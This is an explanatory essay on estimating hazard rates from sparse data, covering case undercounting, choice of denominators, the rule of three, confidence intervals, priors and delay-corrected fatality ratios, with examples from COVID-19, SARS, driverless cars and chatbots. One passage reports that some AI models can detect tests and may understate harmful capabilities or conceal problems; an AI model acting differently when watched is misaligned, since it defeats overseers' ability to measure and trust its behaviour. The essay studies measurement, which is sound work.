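# Early hazard estimation from sparse data, from epidemics to new AI systems

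## Hazard rates, exposure and the ways early data mislead

Early hazard estimation means estimating numerically how dangerous something is while it is still new and there is little evidence about it. Epidemiologists do it in the first weeks of an outbreak, when they know of a few hundred cases and want to know what share of infected people will die. Engineers do it for new vehicles, drug regulators do it for newly approved medicines, and researchers now attempt it for artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots. They nearly always divide the number of harmful events by the number of opportunities for harm. Early on, though, the records include only the events somebody happened to notice, and usually nobody has measured the opportunities.

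Early hazard estimates are often wrong by a large factor, and often in a direction that a careful reader could have predicted. Epidemiologists have long made such estimates and later checked them against better data, so epidemics are useful for studying where the errors come from.

### Hazard, risk and rate

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Ranking diseases by probability alone can give the opposite order to ranking them by severity alone. Colds, for example, are very common but almost never serious, while rabies is rare in most rich countries but nearly always fatal once symptoms begin.

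The meaning of "hazard" varies a little. Safety engineers tend to use it for the source of the harm, as does *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for AI. *Name it to tame it*, a set of definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an "AI incident" as involving actual harm and an "AI hazard" as involving only potential harm, so a long list of AI hazards does not show how many injuries have occurred.

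A hazard rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, such as deaths per infection or crashes per million miles. The count on top is the numerator. The count underneath, the denominator, is the number of opportunities for harm. Exposure is the general word for contact with the source of harm, whether the unit is infections, miles, users, messages or test runs. (In survival statistics "hazard rate" has a narrower meaning, the momentary rate among people who have not yet had the event.)

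A bare count of reports mixes the hazard rate with two other things:

reported events = share of events that reach the record × hazard rate × exposure

If reports of AI harm double in a year, the count alone cannot show why. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists four possible explanations: the systems fail more often, people report more, detection has improved, or companies have deployed twice as much AI.

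Comparing counts over time partly corrects for incomplete recording. If the share of events recorded stays the same from year to year, it cancels when an analyst divides the second year's count by the first. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* and trust trends more than levels. The argument works if the share is constant, but that is a lot to assume in the first months of anything new.

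### From an event to a statistic

Ascertainment is the process of noticing and counting events. It usually has several steps, and some events are missed at each one. Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*, quantified each step for the city's first wave, from March to 23 May 2020, excluding long-term care homes.

| Step | Share who pass it | Left of 100 infections |
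|---|---|---|
| The infected person develops symptoms | 83% | 83 |
| The person meets the official criteria for a test | 43% | 36 |
| The person seeks care | 37% | 13 |
| The person gets a test | 70% | 9 |
| The test detects the virus | 79% | 7 |
| The result reaches Toronto Public Health | 80% | 6 |

The right-hand column is simple multiplication. Desta and colleagues gave each share a range instead of a single value, repeated the multiplication 10,000 times, and estimated about 18 infections for every reported case, with most runs falling between 12 and 29. The evidence is much weaker for the share of people seeking care who got tested than for the other shares. In the city's survey, only about a fifth of the people who sought care said they had been tested. The researchers thought this was too low to believe, so they used it as the minimum and took their most likely value, 75%, from work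 on an influenza pandemic. If they had used the survey figure instead, the multiplier would have been three to four times as large.

Missed mild cases account for much of the undercount. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* separates under-ascertainment, where a sick person never contacts a health service, from under-reporting, where the person does but the illness is misdiagnosed or the case isn't passed on. Better paperwork fixes only under-reporting. Because deaths are much harder to miss than mild illnesses, early figures for deaths per known case tend to be too high, as Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015) explain in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*.

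The delay between diagnosis and death biases the estimate in the other direction. A patient who is diagnosed today and will die in three weeks already counts as a case but not yet as a death, so deaths divided by cases is too low while an epidemic is growing. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Records of AI failures also lag, including those in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean delay of 170 days in reporting the database's self-driving car incidents.

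For most AI harms, journalists do the filtering that the doctor does in Toronto, and they select for newsworthiness. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, draws on three public collections that depend mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. According to its limitations section, such sources favour acute, alarming events that end up in court, while a slow harm such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a reportable event. Media selection also changes over time, in ways that no single multiplier could correct for. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes two opposite tendencies in the AI Incident Database: public excitement about AI brings in more reports just as use is growing, but individual incidents may attract less coverage later, as the technology becomes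 routine.

Then someone has to classify the event, and the definition can change overnight. From 12 February 2020 the Chinese authorities accepted a doctor's clinical diagnosis as confirmation of COVID-19 in Hubei, the province at the centre of the outbreak, where they had previously required a positive laboratory test. The daily number of confirmed cases went from 2,015 to 15,151, according to *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China*. Toronto's testing criteria had a quieter effect of the same kind. For each reported case, Desta and colleagues estimate about 23 people with symptoms in the period up to 12 March and about 12 from 10 April, so a perfectly steady number of sick people would have looked like a doubling. (The ranges around those two figures overlap, so the exact factor is uncertain.)

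Definitions also differ from place to place. *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* found that 92% of the countries it covered used case definitions that differed from the World Health Organization's. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), AI researchers had no common definition of "incident" as of July 2025. That paper's working definition includes near misses as well as actual harms.

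The last step is the division, and a common mistake is to use whatever denominator is available. Santoro gives the example of hiring. Calculating a rate of discrimination would require the number of individual hiring decisions that AI shaped, which nobody knows. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but that figure doesn't measure how many decisions AI shaped.

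Even when every event is recorded and the denominator is right, counts vary by chance. If a harm occurs three times a year on average, and the events are independent, about one year in five will have one event or none, and nearly as many will have five or more. Someone who saw one event last year and five this year would probably conclude that the danger had grown, even if the average rate had not changed. Confidence limits show how large this uncertainty is, but they don't account for cases missed because people were never tested.

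### The same harms at different rates

Even with accurate denominators, analysts must choose which one to use. A hypothetical chatbot has an operator who, unrealistically, catches every harmful reply. Between April and September, the chatbot gains users, and each user sends more messages.

| | April | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 60 | 150 | up 150% |
| Users | 1 million | 2 million | up 100% |
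| Messages | 50 million | 200 million | up 300% |
| Harmful replies per million users | 60 | 75 | up 25% |
| Harmful replies per million messages | 1.2 | 0.75 | down 38% |
| Harmful replies per day | 2 | 5 | up 150% |

All of these rates are correct. An engineer checking whether the software has become safer to use should look at the rate per message, which fell. A parent deciding whether to let a child use the chatbot for a month has more reason to look at the rate per user, which rose because the average user now sends 100 messages a month, up from 50. A helpline deciding how many people should answer the phones needs the number per day. A company and its critics could contradict each other while both quoting true figures from this table. The rate per user also doesn't show how the harmful replies were distributed. The 60 in April might have gone to 60 people, or to six people ten times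 each.

Mengesha and colleagues try to make the choice explicit with a template: among which people or systems, given what opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur per period? The same harm can fill the template in several legitimate ways. Santoro points out that in hospitals the denominator could be every output of an AI model, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is running. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the rate per output may look reassuringly low compared with the rate per encounter, even though the same patients were harmed.

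### Capability, propensity and realised harm

Early figures about AI often leave unclear whether the numerator measures capability, propensity or realised harm. Capability is what a system can do when someone uses or prompts it well. Propensity is how often the system does something under given conditions. Realised harm is the harm already done to people or property.

Computer break-ins illustrate the difference between capability, propensity and realised harm. If researchers ask a model to attack a practice network and it succeeds in eight attempts out of ten, they have measured a capability. If they give the same model ten thousand ordinary programming jobs and count how often it attacks something nobody asked it to attack, they have measured a propensity. A count of real organisations with stolen data measures realised harm. People report all three as percentages or counts of "dangerous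 behaviour", and the three are easy to mix up in a headline.

For harm that a system starts on its own, the quantities fit together roughly like this:

harmful events = opportunities × chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × chance that no safeguard stops it

Suppose model A succeeds at some harmful task in 80% of its attempts, but makes an attempt in only one job per million. Model B succeeds in 10% of its attempts and makes one in every ten thousand jobs. With the same number of jobs and the same safeguards, B causes 12.5 times as many harmful events, although A would look more dangerous on any capability test. In deliberate misuse, a person initiates the attempt, so the relevant propensity is how often the model complies instead of refusing.

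Some evidence suggests that capability and behaviour do separate in this way. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the others on benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested traits such as risk aversion and also found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently when their propensities differed. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) proposes following groups of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, much as epidemiologists followed smokers, because a capability test cannot show what the agents do when left to work.

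A system's capabilities limit the harm it can do, but it is hard to prove that a system lacks a capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agreed list of research problems, states that current tests are generally not enough to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A system may fail a test only because the testers put too little effort into elicitation, the use of prompts and tools to bring out what a system can do.

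Inferring how dangerous a model is from the harm it has caused is no more reliable. An absence of recorded harm could mean that the model is harmless, that its safeguards are good, that few people use it, or that nobody is looking for harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates capability from autonomy, external access and weak safeguards when describing how severe harm might occur, and it does not assign a probability to that harm. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that an evaluation is informative about risk only if it considers how people can access the model and how its output could lead to injury.

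### Before mature evaluations exist

An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most AI harms have no agreed evaluation yet. Bengio and colleagues call the research on suitable metrics immature and fragmented, and report that many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they claim to, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Santoro notes that there is also no registry of the use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) and that experts have not agreed on a unit of exposure. Epidemiologists face similar shortages at the start of an outbreak, but a reliable laboratory test and a good population survey do much to fix them.

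AI systems also change between measurements. Using OpenAI's published figures on its chatbot ChatGPT and some simplifying assumptions, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often the default model gave an undesired reply in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The share was about 60% until July 2025, about 20% in August and September after OpenAI changed the default model, and about 8% from October after an update. They extended these shares to other companies' chatbots and estimated about 4 million bad conversations out of 12 million for all of 2025. That is a third, which doesn't match ChatGPT's estimated rate in any of the three periods. A careful estimate published in July would have described a product that most users no longer had by the end of August.

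A company can replace the model behind a chatbot for all its users within days, which can make earlier hazard estimates obsolete. Most epidemics change more slowly. A new variant of a virus can make an old fatality ratio obsolete, but variants usually take weeks or months to displace one another, and the older strain can still be studied in the meantime. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists among its priorities evaluations that still work when a model can detect the test and may therefore understate its harmful capabilities or conceal other problems. Until such evaluations exist, a low rate of bad behaviour in a test could reflect the model's ordinary conduct or only its conduct under test, and repeating the same test will not tell the two apart.

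## What few or no observed events can show

A run of tests without a harmful event puts an upper limit on the hazard rate, and that limit is often higher than people expect. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to ordinary ward beds. Six months later, none of the 100 patients has had a cardiac arrest. The risk looks low, but 100 patients are too few to show that it is zero.

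### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of a harmful event in one trial, where a trial could be a patient, a test run or a mile of driving. If the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of getting through n of them without an event is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

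(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

upper limit ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. For the hospital's 100 patients, the limit is about 3%. By the same calculation, the harm mentioned earlier, which occurs three times a year on average, would not occur at all in about one year in twenty.

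Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests on a chatbot and finds no harmful reply. The 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful replies is then about 0.3%. If the chatbot gives a million replies a day, that rate would mean 3,000 harmful replies a day. The true rate may well be far lower, but these tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one harmful reply a day, the developer would need about 3 million tests with no harmful reply.

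The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would produce no events. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about how likely the various rates were before the tests. Many programs split the 5% between the two ends of an interval, which puts 0.025 in the equation and changes the limit from 3/n to 3.7/n. Two analysts can therefore report limits of 0.30% and 0.37% from the same tests.

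A single event can greatly change an estimate based on none. *The First Positive* considers a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test has produced no false positives in 13,000 people, a doctor who takes the false-positive rate to be zero will conclude that everyone who tests positive has the condition. With one false positive in those 13,000, only 4.9% of people who test positive would have it, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. At the rule-of-three limit, the share would be about 1.7%. A record of no false positives is therefore compatible with a positive result being either certain proof or very weak evidence.

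### Small samples and their error bars

The rule of three is an approximation, and Eypasch and colleagues recommend it only for samples above 30. Solving the same equation exactly gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials, all without an event | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% |

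The rule always errs on the high side, and by 30 trials the difference hardly matters.

The exact method also works when some events have occurred. The upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing the observed number of events or fewer is only 5%. For one event in 1,000 trials, that limit is about 0.47%. A two-sided exact interval, which also gives a lower limit, runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. Those limits differ by a factor of more than 200, so an estimate of "one in a thousand" based on a single event is very loose.

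Most published error bars come from a different formula. Where p̂ is the observed share of events, the standard 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The usual error bar relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. With no events, p̂ is zero, so the square root in its formula is zero and the error bar has zero width. According to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), medical studies that saw no adverse events commonly gave no interval.

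*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) extends the complaint to tests of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. It advises against relying on the central limit theorem (CLT) when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Specialised benchmarks are expensive to build and often have only tens. On a 20-question test of tool use, the standard formula produced some intervals of zero width and others that extended past 100%.

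Bowyer and colleagues then simulated thousands of small evaluations with a known true success rate and measured each kind of interval's coverage, the share of simulations in which it contained that rate. At 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals had a coverage of 92.5%, and they did worse with fewer. The Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that keeps a sensible width even with no events, did well at all sizes, as did a simple Bayesian interval. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the standard formula is fine when its assumptions hold, but reply that it is hard to tell in advance how large a sample is large enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse for large samples.

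The shortfall from 95% to 92.5% understates the problem for hazards because it is an average over success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Hazard rates are close to zero, where the formula performs worst. If the true rate is 1%, about 37% of tests with 100 questions will produce no events, and the error bar in each of those tests will have zero width and miss the true value.

Later comparisons support the recommendation but suggest that the problem is milder on ordinary data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested a close relative of the standard interval on yes-or-no scores. With 15 items, its coverage was 72% in simulations and 86% on real evaluation data. With 100 items, it was 91% in simulations and 95% on the real data. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed between 94% and 97% in all four cases. The gap was much wider between their lowest coverages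 in the simulations, which were 17% for the standard type and 91% for Wilson. A researcher measuring a score near 50% on 100 questions can probably use the standard formula without much harm. For rare events, the Wilson interval or the exact one is better.

Researchers disagree about which of those two intervals to use. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because the exact interval is wider than it needs to be. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that the exact interval's coverage is nearly always above 95%, but describes the extra width as a modest drawback. It also reports that Wilson's coverage could fall to 89% in an extreme case with 11 observations. For a hazard, setting the upper limit slightly too high is usually safer than setting it too low.

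### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each hazard rate was before the data. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior, which allows statements such as "there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%", though how reliable such statements are depends on the prior.

The oldest prior of this kind treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s events in n trials, the probability of an event in the next trial is then

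(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes a uniform prior and estimates the probability of an event on the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of events in n trials. After 1,000 trials without an event, the estimate is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. Its estimate is (s + ½)/(n + 1), or about 0.05% for the same trials. The 95% upper limits are 0.30% with the uniform prior and 0.19% with the Jeffreys prior.

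Statisticians offer both priors as neutral starting points, yet one gives an estimate twice as high as the other, even after a million trials without an event. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts as a reason to use real background knowledge in the prior. It also warns that estimates set high for safety can lead to bad decisions when used in later calculations. For example, a hospital might compare an old procedure, with a known complication rate of 0.5%, to a new one with no complications in 100 patients. If it used the 3% limit as its best estimate for the new procedure, it would reject the procedure merely because few patients had undergone it.

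For events per hour or per mile, analysts often pair a gamma prior with a Poisson model of the counts. The Poisson model assumes that events arrive independently at a constant average rate. The gamma prior has two settings, a and b, and works roughly as if the analyst had already seen a events in b units of exposure. After x further events in t further units, the estimated rate is

(a + x)/(b + t)

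Suppose two analysts study the same chatbot. The worried one starts with a prior equivalent to having seen 2 harmful replies in 200 uses, and the relaxed one with a prior equivalent to having seen 1 in 10,000. They then see the same data, which contain exactly one harmful reply per 1,000 uses.

| Data so far | Worried analyst, per 10,000 uses | Relaxed analyst, per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
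| 1 event in 1,000 uses | 25 | 1.8 |
| 10 events in 10,000 uses | 11.8 | 5.5 |
| 100 events in 100,000 uses | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 events in 1 million uses | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The two analysts' estimates start a hundredfold apart and differ by about 11% after 100 events. The relaxed analyst's estimate takes longer to reach the observed rate because that prior counts for as much as 10,000 uses, while the worried analyst's counts for 200. With no events, both estimates would fall towards zero, but after a million uses the worried analyst's would still be about twice the relaxed analyst's. A prior loses influence as events accumulate, so the choice of prior matters more for a very safe system, which produces few events.

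### Rates too low to test

Some systems must be more reliable than any practical test could confirm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They don't consider this requirement absurd, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

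They use the gamma-Poisson model with a prior that represents near-total ignorance. If software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. It has a 95% chance of running about 53 more. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would first require a billion failure-free hours of testing, which would take about 114,000 years on a single machine.

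An optimistic prior can shorten the test, but then the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the software had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 45.8%, so the test raises it by about four percentage points.

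Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In data from one command and control system, the estimated time between failures grew by a factor of 3.6 while the cumulative testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, so those that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite an analysis of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A developer's good track record also gives limited assurance. By Laplace's rule, a method that has produced a sufficiently reliable product ten times out of ten still has a one in twelve chance of failing the next time.

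Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject and stood by their message, though they objected to readers who had taken from it a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the budget. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and other doubts then became more important, such as whether the program that checks the results is itself trustworthy. Language models pose the same difficulty. A million test prompts may be affordable, but a judge that overlooks fewer than one harmful reply in a million is much harder to come by. (Some researchers instead extrapolate from a modest sample to rates beyond its reach, which requires an assumption about how the rare cases behave.)

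In the best-known example, the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Applying the rule of three, which divides three by that rate, shows that the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. If some deaths occurred, the required distance would be considerably longer.

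| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For the second row, the relative error of a count x is about 1.96/√x, so a precision of 20% requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The third row assumes that the cars are 20% safer and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they were only 5% safer, the distance would be 215 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. A larger fleet would cover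 these distances sooner, but it would put many more unproven cars on the road.

Crashes are common enough to test for, and the quality of the comparison matters more than the distance driven. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, but an estimated 382 when unreported crashes are included, so the choice of benchmark changes the target by a factor of two. The human record also changes over time; the death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Peter Bishop suggested on a system safety mailing list that a million miles might be enough for crashes. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added the condition that the cars must face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers, so a million miles on sunny suburban roads would not be enough.

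### Repeated trials that are not independent

All these formulas assume independent trials, and tests of AI systems often break that assumption. A developer who runs one prompt 1,000 times without a failure learns a lot about that prompt but very little about others. The same problem arises when tests share a template, a passage of text or a software project.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If trials come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group, then

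effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, 1,000 clean runs, with 100 runs of each of 10 prompts, count as 1,000 independent trials, and the upper limit is 0.3%. If ρ is 0.2, they count as 48 trials, and the limit is about 6%. If every run of a prompt ends the same way, ρ is 1, the runs count as 10 trials, and the limit is 26%. With ρ at 0.2, spreading the 1,000 runs over 100 prompts would make them count as 357 trials and lower the limit to about 0.8%.

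A record with no events has no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the value has to come from other data. Qiu (2026) tested how well this works in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using school mathematics problems generated from templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so 100 problems from 10 templates carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Error bars that ignored the templates were almost as narrow with 10 templates as with 100, but their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Widening them with a correlation estimated from other questions brought coverage back to 93% or more for the ordinary score, but didn't fully fix the error bars for a score based on whether any of 16 attempts succeeded.

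The loss is smaller when the items within each group are less alike. In the same study, 40 programming tasks from only two software projects were worth about 26 tasks drawn at random. The loss was larger in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), where repeated trials shared a prompt, a history and a game. Accounting for the sharing made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times wider, and the interval for all models together 7.6 times wider. Because interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, an interval 4.1 times wider corresponds to losing about 94% of the sample.

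No statistical correction can make up for a lack of variety in the tests. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when language models intervene to protect someone, collected 30 results for each combination of model and setting, all based on a single scenario. When a behaviour never occurred in 30 results, the Wilson interval for its rate has an upper limit of 11.4%. According to the paper, its intervals describe variation within that scenario and don't support conclusions about others.

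Copies of one AI agent raise the same problem. They share the model's flaws, so a thousand copies on the same task may all make a mistake or all avoid it. Littlewood and Strigini report that even when different teams wrote versions of the same software, the versions failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Identical copies are likely to differ much less than those versions did.

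### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval covers only chance error. Besides the unnoticed cases already discussed, it leaves out differences between test prompts and the ones real users write, and any mistake in the risk model itself. In Qiu's programming tasks, for example, choosing tasks from a few software projects made the intervals too narrow. It also lowered the average score by three or four percentage points, a shift that wider intervals can allow for but not remove.

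More data can make a hazard estimate more misleading when the data are biased. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 4 of every 1,000 real conversations, but the developer's test prompts miss half of the situations that cause harmful replies, so the tests find 2 per 1,000.

| Tests | Harmful replies found | 95% interval, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1.2 to 3.1 |
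| 100,000 | 200 | 1.7 to 2.3 |

Only the smallest test's interval contains the true rate of 4, and only because the interval is so wide. With 100,000 tests, the developer has a precise estimate of the wrong quantity and could not detect the error from the results. Detecting it would take a different sample, such as a random selection of real conversations.

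## Fatality ratios estimated while an epidemic is growing

Deaths divided by reported cases can give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity, as the 100,000 chatbot tests did. But epidemiologists are in a better position than the chatbot's developer because they know the direction of the two main errors and can often estimate their size.

### Deaths per case and deaths per infection

The case fatality ratio (CFR) is deaths divided by diagnosed cases, and the infection fatality ratio (IFR) is deaths divided by all infections, diagnosed or not. The World Health Organization (WHO) draws the same distinction in *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020). Other ratios lie in between, such as the symptomatic version that Lipsitch and colleagues describe, which counts only infected people with certain symptoms. They point out that a "case" may be a confirmed, probable or suspected infection, and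 that analysts rarely state the period over which they count deaths.

A doctor whose patient has just tested positive needs something close to the case fatality ratio, but a health ministry that expects half the population to catch the virus needs the infection fatality ratio. If the ministry used the case fatality ratio, it would greatly overestimate deaths.

Early in an epidemic, the reported figure is a poor estimate of either. Deaths still to come make the ratio too low, which epidemiologists call censoring, and missed mild infections make it too high, which they call preferential ascertainment of severe cases.

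### Correcting for the delay

Today's deaths are mostly among people who fell ill weeks ago, when the epidemic was smaller. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009) correct the fatality ratio for this delay in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, using only the dates on which cases fell ill, the number of deaths and the usual time from onset to death.

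The calculation starts with the growth rate, r. If cases double every d days, r = ln 2 / d, so a doubling time of 5 days gives about 0.139 per day. The analyst then needs the distribution of the time from onset to death among people who die. Together they give the factor of underestimation, u, which is the share of eventual deaths among the reported cases that have already happened:

u = average of e^(−r × delay) over fatal cases

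corrected ratio = (deaths so far / cases so far) / u

If every death came exactly T days after onset, u would be e^(−rT), which equals 2^(−T/d). If the delays followed an exponential distribution with mean T, in which many deaths come quickly and a few very late, u would be 1/(1 + rT). In an example from Lipsitch and colleagues, the delay is fixed at three weeks and cases double every two weeks, so the crude ratio is too low by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. When growth is not exponential, the analyst can multiply each day's new cases by the share of fatal illnesses that would have ended by now.

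Nishiura and colleagues tested the method on the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in Hong Kong. Using only data up to 27 March, they estimated that 18.1% of confirmed cases would die, with a 95% interval from 10.5% to 28.1%. The final figure was 17.2%, or 302 deaths among 1,755 cases. The estimate was close, but they took the mean delay of 35.9 days as known. SARS was a new disease, so nobody in Hong Kong that March could have known the delay so precisely.

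Growth also distorts estimates of the delay from onset to death. Most patients in a growing epidemic fell ill recently, so the deaths recorded so far are disproportionately the quick ones. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* (Verity, Okell and colleagues, 2020) used 24 early deaths from COVID-19 in mainland China, the only ones with usable dates. After allowing for growth, it estimated a mean delay of 18.8 days, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 15.7 to 49.7 days. The upper end was so high because many slower deaths could have been missing from such a small early sample. Adding data from after the epidemic in China had declined gave a mean of 17.8 days, with an interval from 16.9 to 19.2.

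Dividing deaths by deaths plus recoveries, ignoring unresolved cases, works well when death and recovery take about equally long. According to Garske, Legrand and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the severity of the novel influenza A/H1N1 pandemic*, this was the case for SARS. The method would give too low a ratio for influenza, where mild cases typically recover in four to seven days but deaths in the 1918 pandemic took nine days on average. For COVID-19 it would give too high a ratio, since Verity and colleagues estimated 24.7 days from onset to recovery, a week longer than from onset to death.

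Delay also weakens the evidence from a record with no deaths. In Nishiura and colleagues' data on the new influenza of 2009, the United States had 42 cases by 21 April and no deaths. The exact method from the previous section gives a 95% upper limit of 6.9% on the fatality ratio. But most of those people had fallen ill too recently for a death to have occurred, so the 42 cases count as only about 13, and the limit rises to 21.2%. Canada's 91 cases without a death count as about 16, with a limit of 16.8%.

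### A ratio that is right by accident

Suppose that a virus kills 1% of the people it infects, infections double every 5 days, deaths occur 18 days after symptoms start, and testing finds one infection in ten. For simplicity, suppose also that symptoms start and testing happens on the day of infection, and that officials record every death. When total infections reach 100,000, officials know of 10,000. Eighteen days is 3.6 doublings, so 18 days earlier the total was 100,000 × 2^(−3.6), or about 8,200. Of those people, 1%, or 82, have died. Officials divide 82 by 10,000 and announce a fatality ratio of 0.8%.

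The delay lowered the estimate to 0.08 times the true ratio, and the missed infections raised it tenfold. The result is close to 1% only because these errors happen to nearly cancel, and it will rise as soon as the epidemic slows.

| Infections double every | Delay multiplies the ratio by | Missed infections multiply it by | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8% |
| 10 days | 0.29 | 10 | 2.9% |
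| 20 days | 0.54 | 10 | 5.4% |
| Epidemic over | 1 | 10 | 10% |

The virus is equally dangerous in every row, and each row assumes that growth has been steady for some time. Anyone following the announcements would see the ratio rise more than twelvefold and might well conclude that the virus was becoming deadlier. Garske and colleagues report that the rising ratio for SARS caused concern that the virus was mutating.

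Correcting only one of the errors makes the estimate much worse. Allowing for the delay but not for missed infections gives 10%, ten times the true ratio, while allowing for missed infections but not for the delay gives 0.08%, about a twelfth of the true ratio.

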